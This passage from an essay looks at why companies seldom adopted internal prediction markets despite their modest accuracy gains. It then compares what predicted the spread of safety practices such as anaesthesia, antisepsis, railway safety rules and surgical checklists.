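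Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz published the most detailed study of corporate prediction markets in 2015, using data from Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company. Few employees traded, the prizes were small, and Google's traders were too optimistic about their own company. The markets still forecast better than the firms' experts at all three companies, reducing the average squared error by as much as 25%. At Hewlett-Packard in the late 1990s, small employee markets were more accurate than the official sales forecast in six cases out of eight.

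Few companies made these prediction markets part of how they make decisions. Google's market opened in 2005 and later closed, although employees started another in 2020. Cowgill and Zitzewitz noted that businesses had been slow to adopt such markets.

Robin Hanson, an economist who helped develop prediction markets, thinks many managers don't want the information. Companies use forecasts for more than prediction. An optimistic deadline, for example, can motivate a team. A manager whose project fails would also like to say that nobody could have foreseen it, which is hard to do if a market gave the project a 30% chance of success three months earlier. The people who would have to approve the market are therefore personally worse off if it is accurate, while most of the benefit goes to shareholders.

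A less cynical explanation is that the markets aren't worth the trouble. A 25% cut in squared error makes the typical error only about 13% smaller. In 2010, Sharad Goel and colleagues compared prediction markets with polls and simple statistical models on thousands of sporting events and films, and found that the markets' advantage was surprisingly small. To get that advantage, a company has to write questions with clear answers and persuade busy employees to trade on them. Executives care more about questions like "Should we enter this business?", which are harder to settle than "Will we sell 10,000 units by June?"

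If Hanson is right, managers will also resist a cheap poll that exposes problems in their own projects, but will welcome accurate forecasts of a competitor's sales. If the markets just cost more than they are worth, managers will be willing to use the poll. None of the studies above tested these predictions, so weak demand for accurate information is a plausible explanation but not an established one.

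Public prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket have meanwhile attracted billions of dollars in trades, many of them on sports and elections. The same mechanism spread much further once it gave people a way to bet, which they already wanted to do, and produced forecasts as a by-product.

### Which predictors recur

The most consistent predictor of whether a safety practice spreads is whether it benefits the person who has to act. This distinguishes anaesthesia, which spread quickly, from antisepsis, which spread slowly. It also helps to explain why railways neglected accidents that cost them little and why managers might avoid a market that could embarrass them. Checklists fit the pattern less well. Hospitals gained from reporting that they used one, whether or not patients benefited, so the gain to hospitals predicted how widely the checklist spread but not how well it worked.

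Visible results mattered in at least three of the histories. Surgeons could see pain but not germs, and Ontario's ministry could check forms but not conversations. On the railways, the government's first national accident statistics strengthened the campaign for a law. The advantage of prediction markets may also be hard to see, since one good forecast could be luck, but nobody has shown that this is why companies dropped them.

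Of these four cases, only the railways suggest that a safety practice needs a common standard and a binding deadline to spread. Surgeons, hospitals and companies could each have acted without the others. The evidence that a practice can be adopted and leave outcomes almost unchanged comes mainly from the checklists, though Gujarat's auditors and the hospital reporting systems that missed most harm had similar defects.

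Two of Rogers's other attributes, simplicity and trialability, predicted success poorly. Anaesthesia spread in months despite being complicated, and the checklist often achieved little even though it was simple. Trialability helped Morton, whose demonstration convinced people on the spot, but Lister also invited surgeons to try his method and persuaded few of them. Companies could easily try prediction markets, but they could also easily stop using them.

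These four histories were also chosen because each illustrates an explanation, so they can't show how common each obstacle is. But they are evidence against treating price as the usual obstacle. Many hospitals still neglect skin-to-skin care, even though it is free. American railways re-equipped more than a million freight cars after lobbyists had warned that the expense would bankrupt them.
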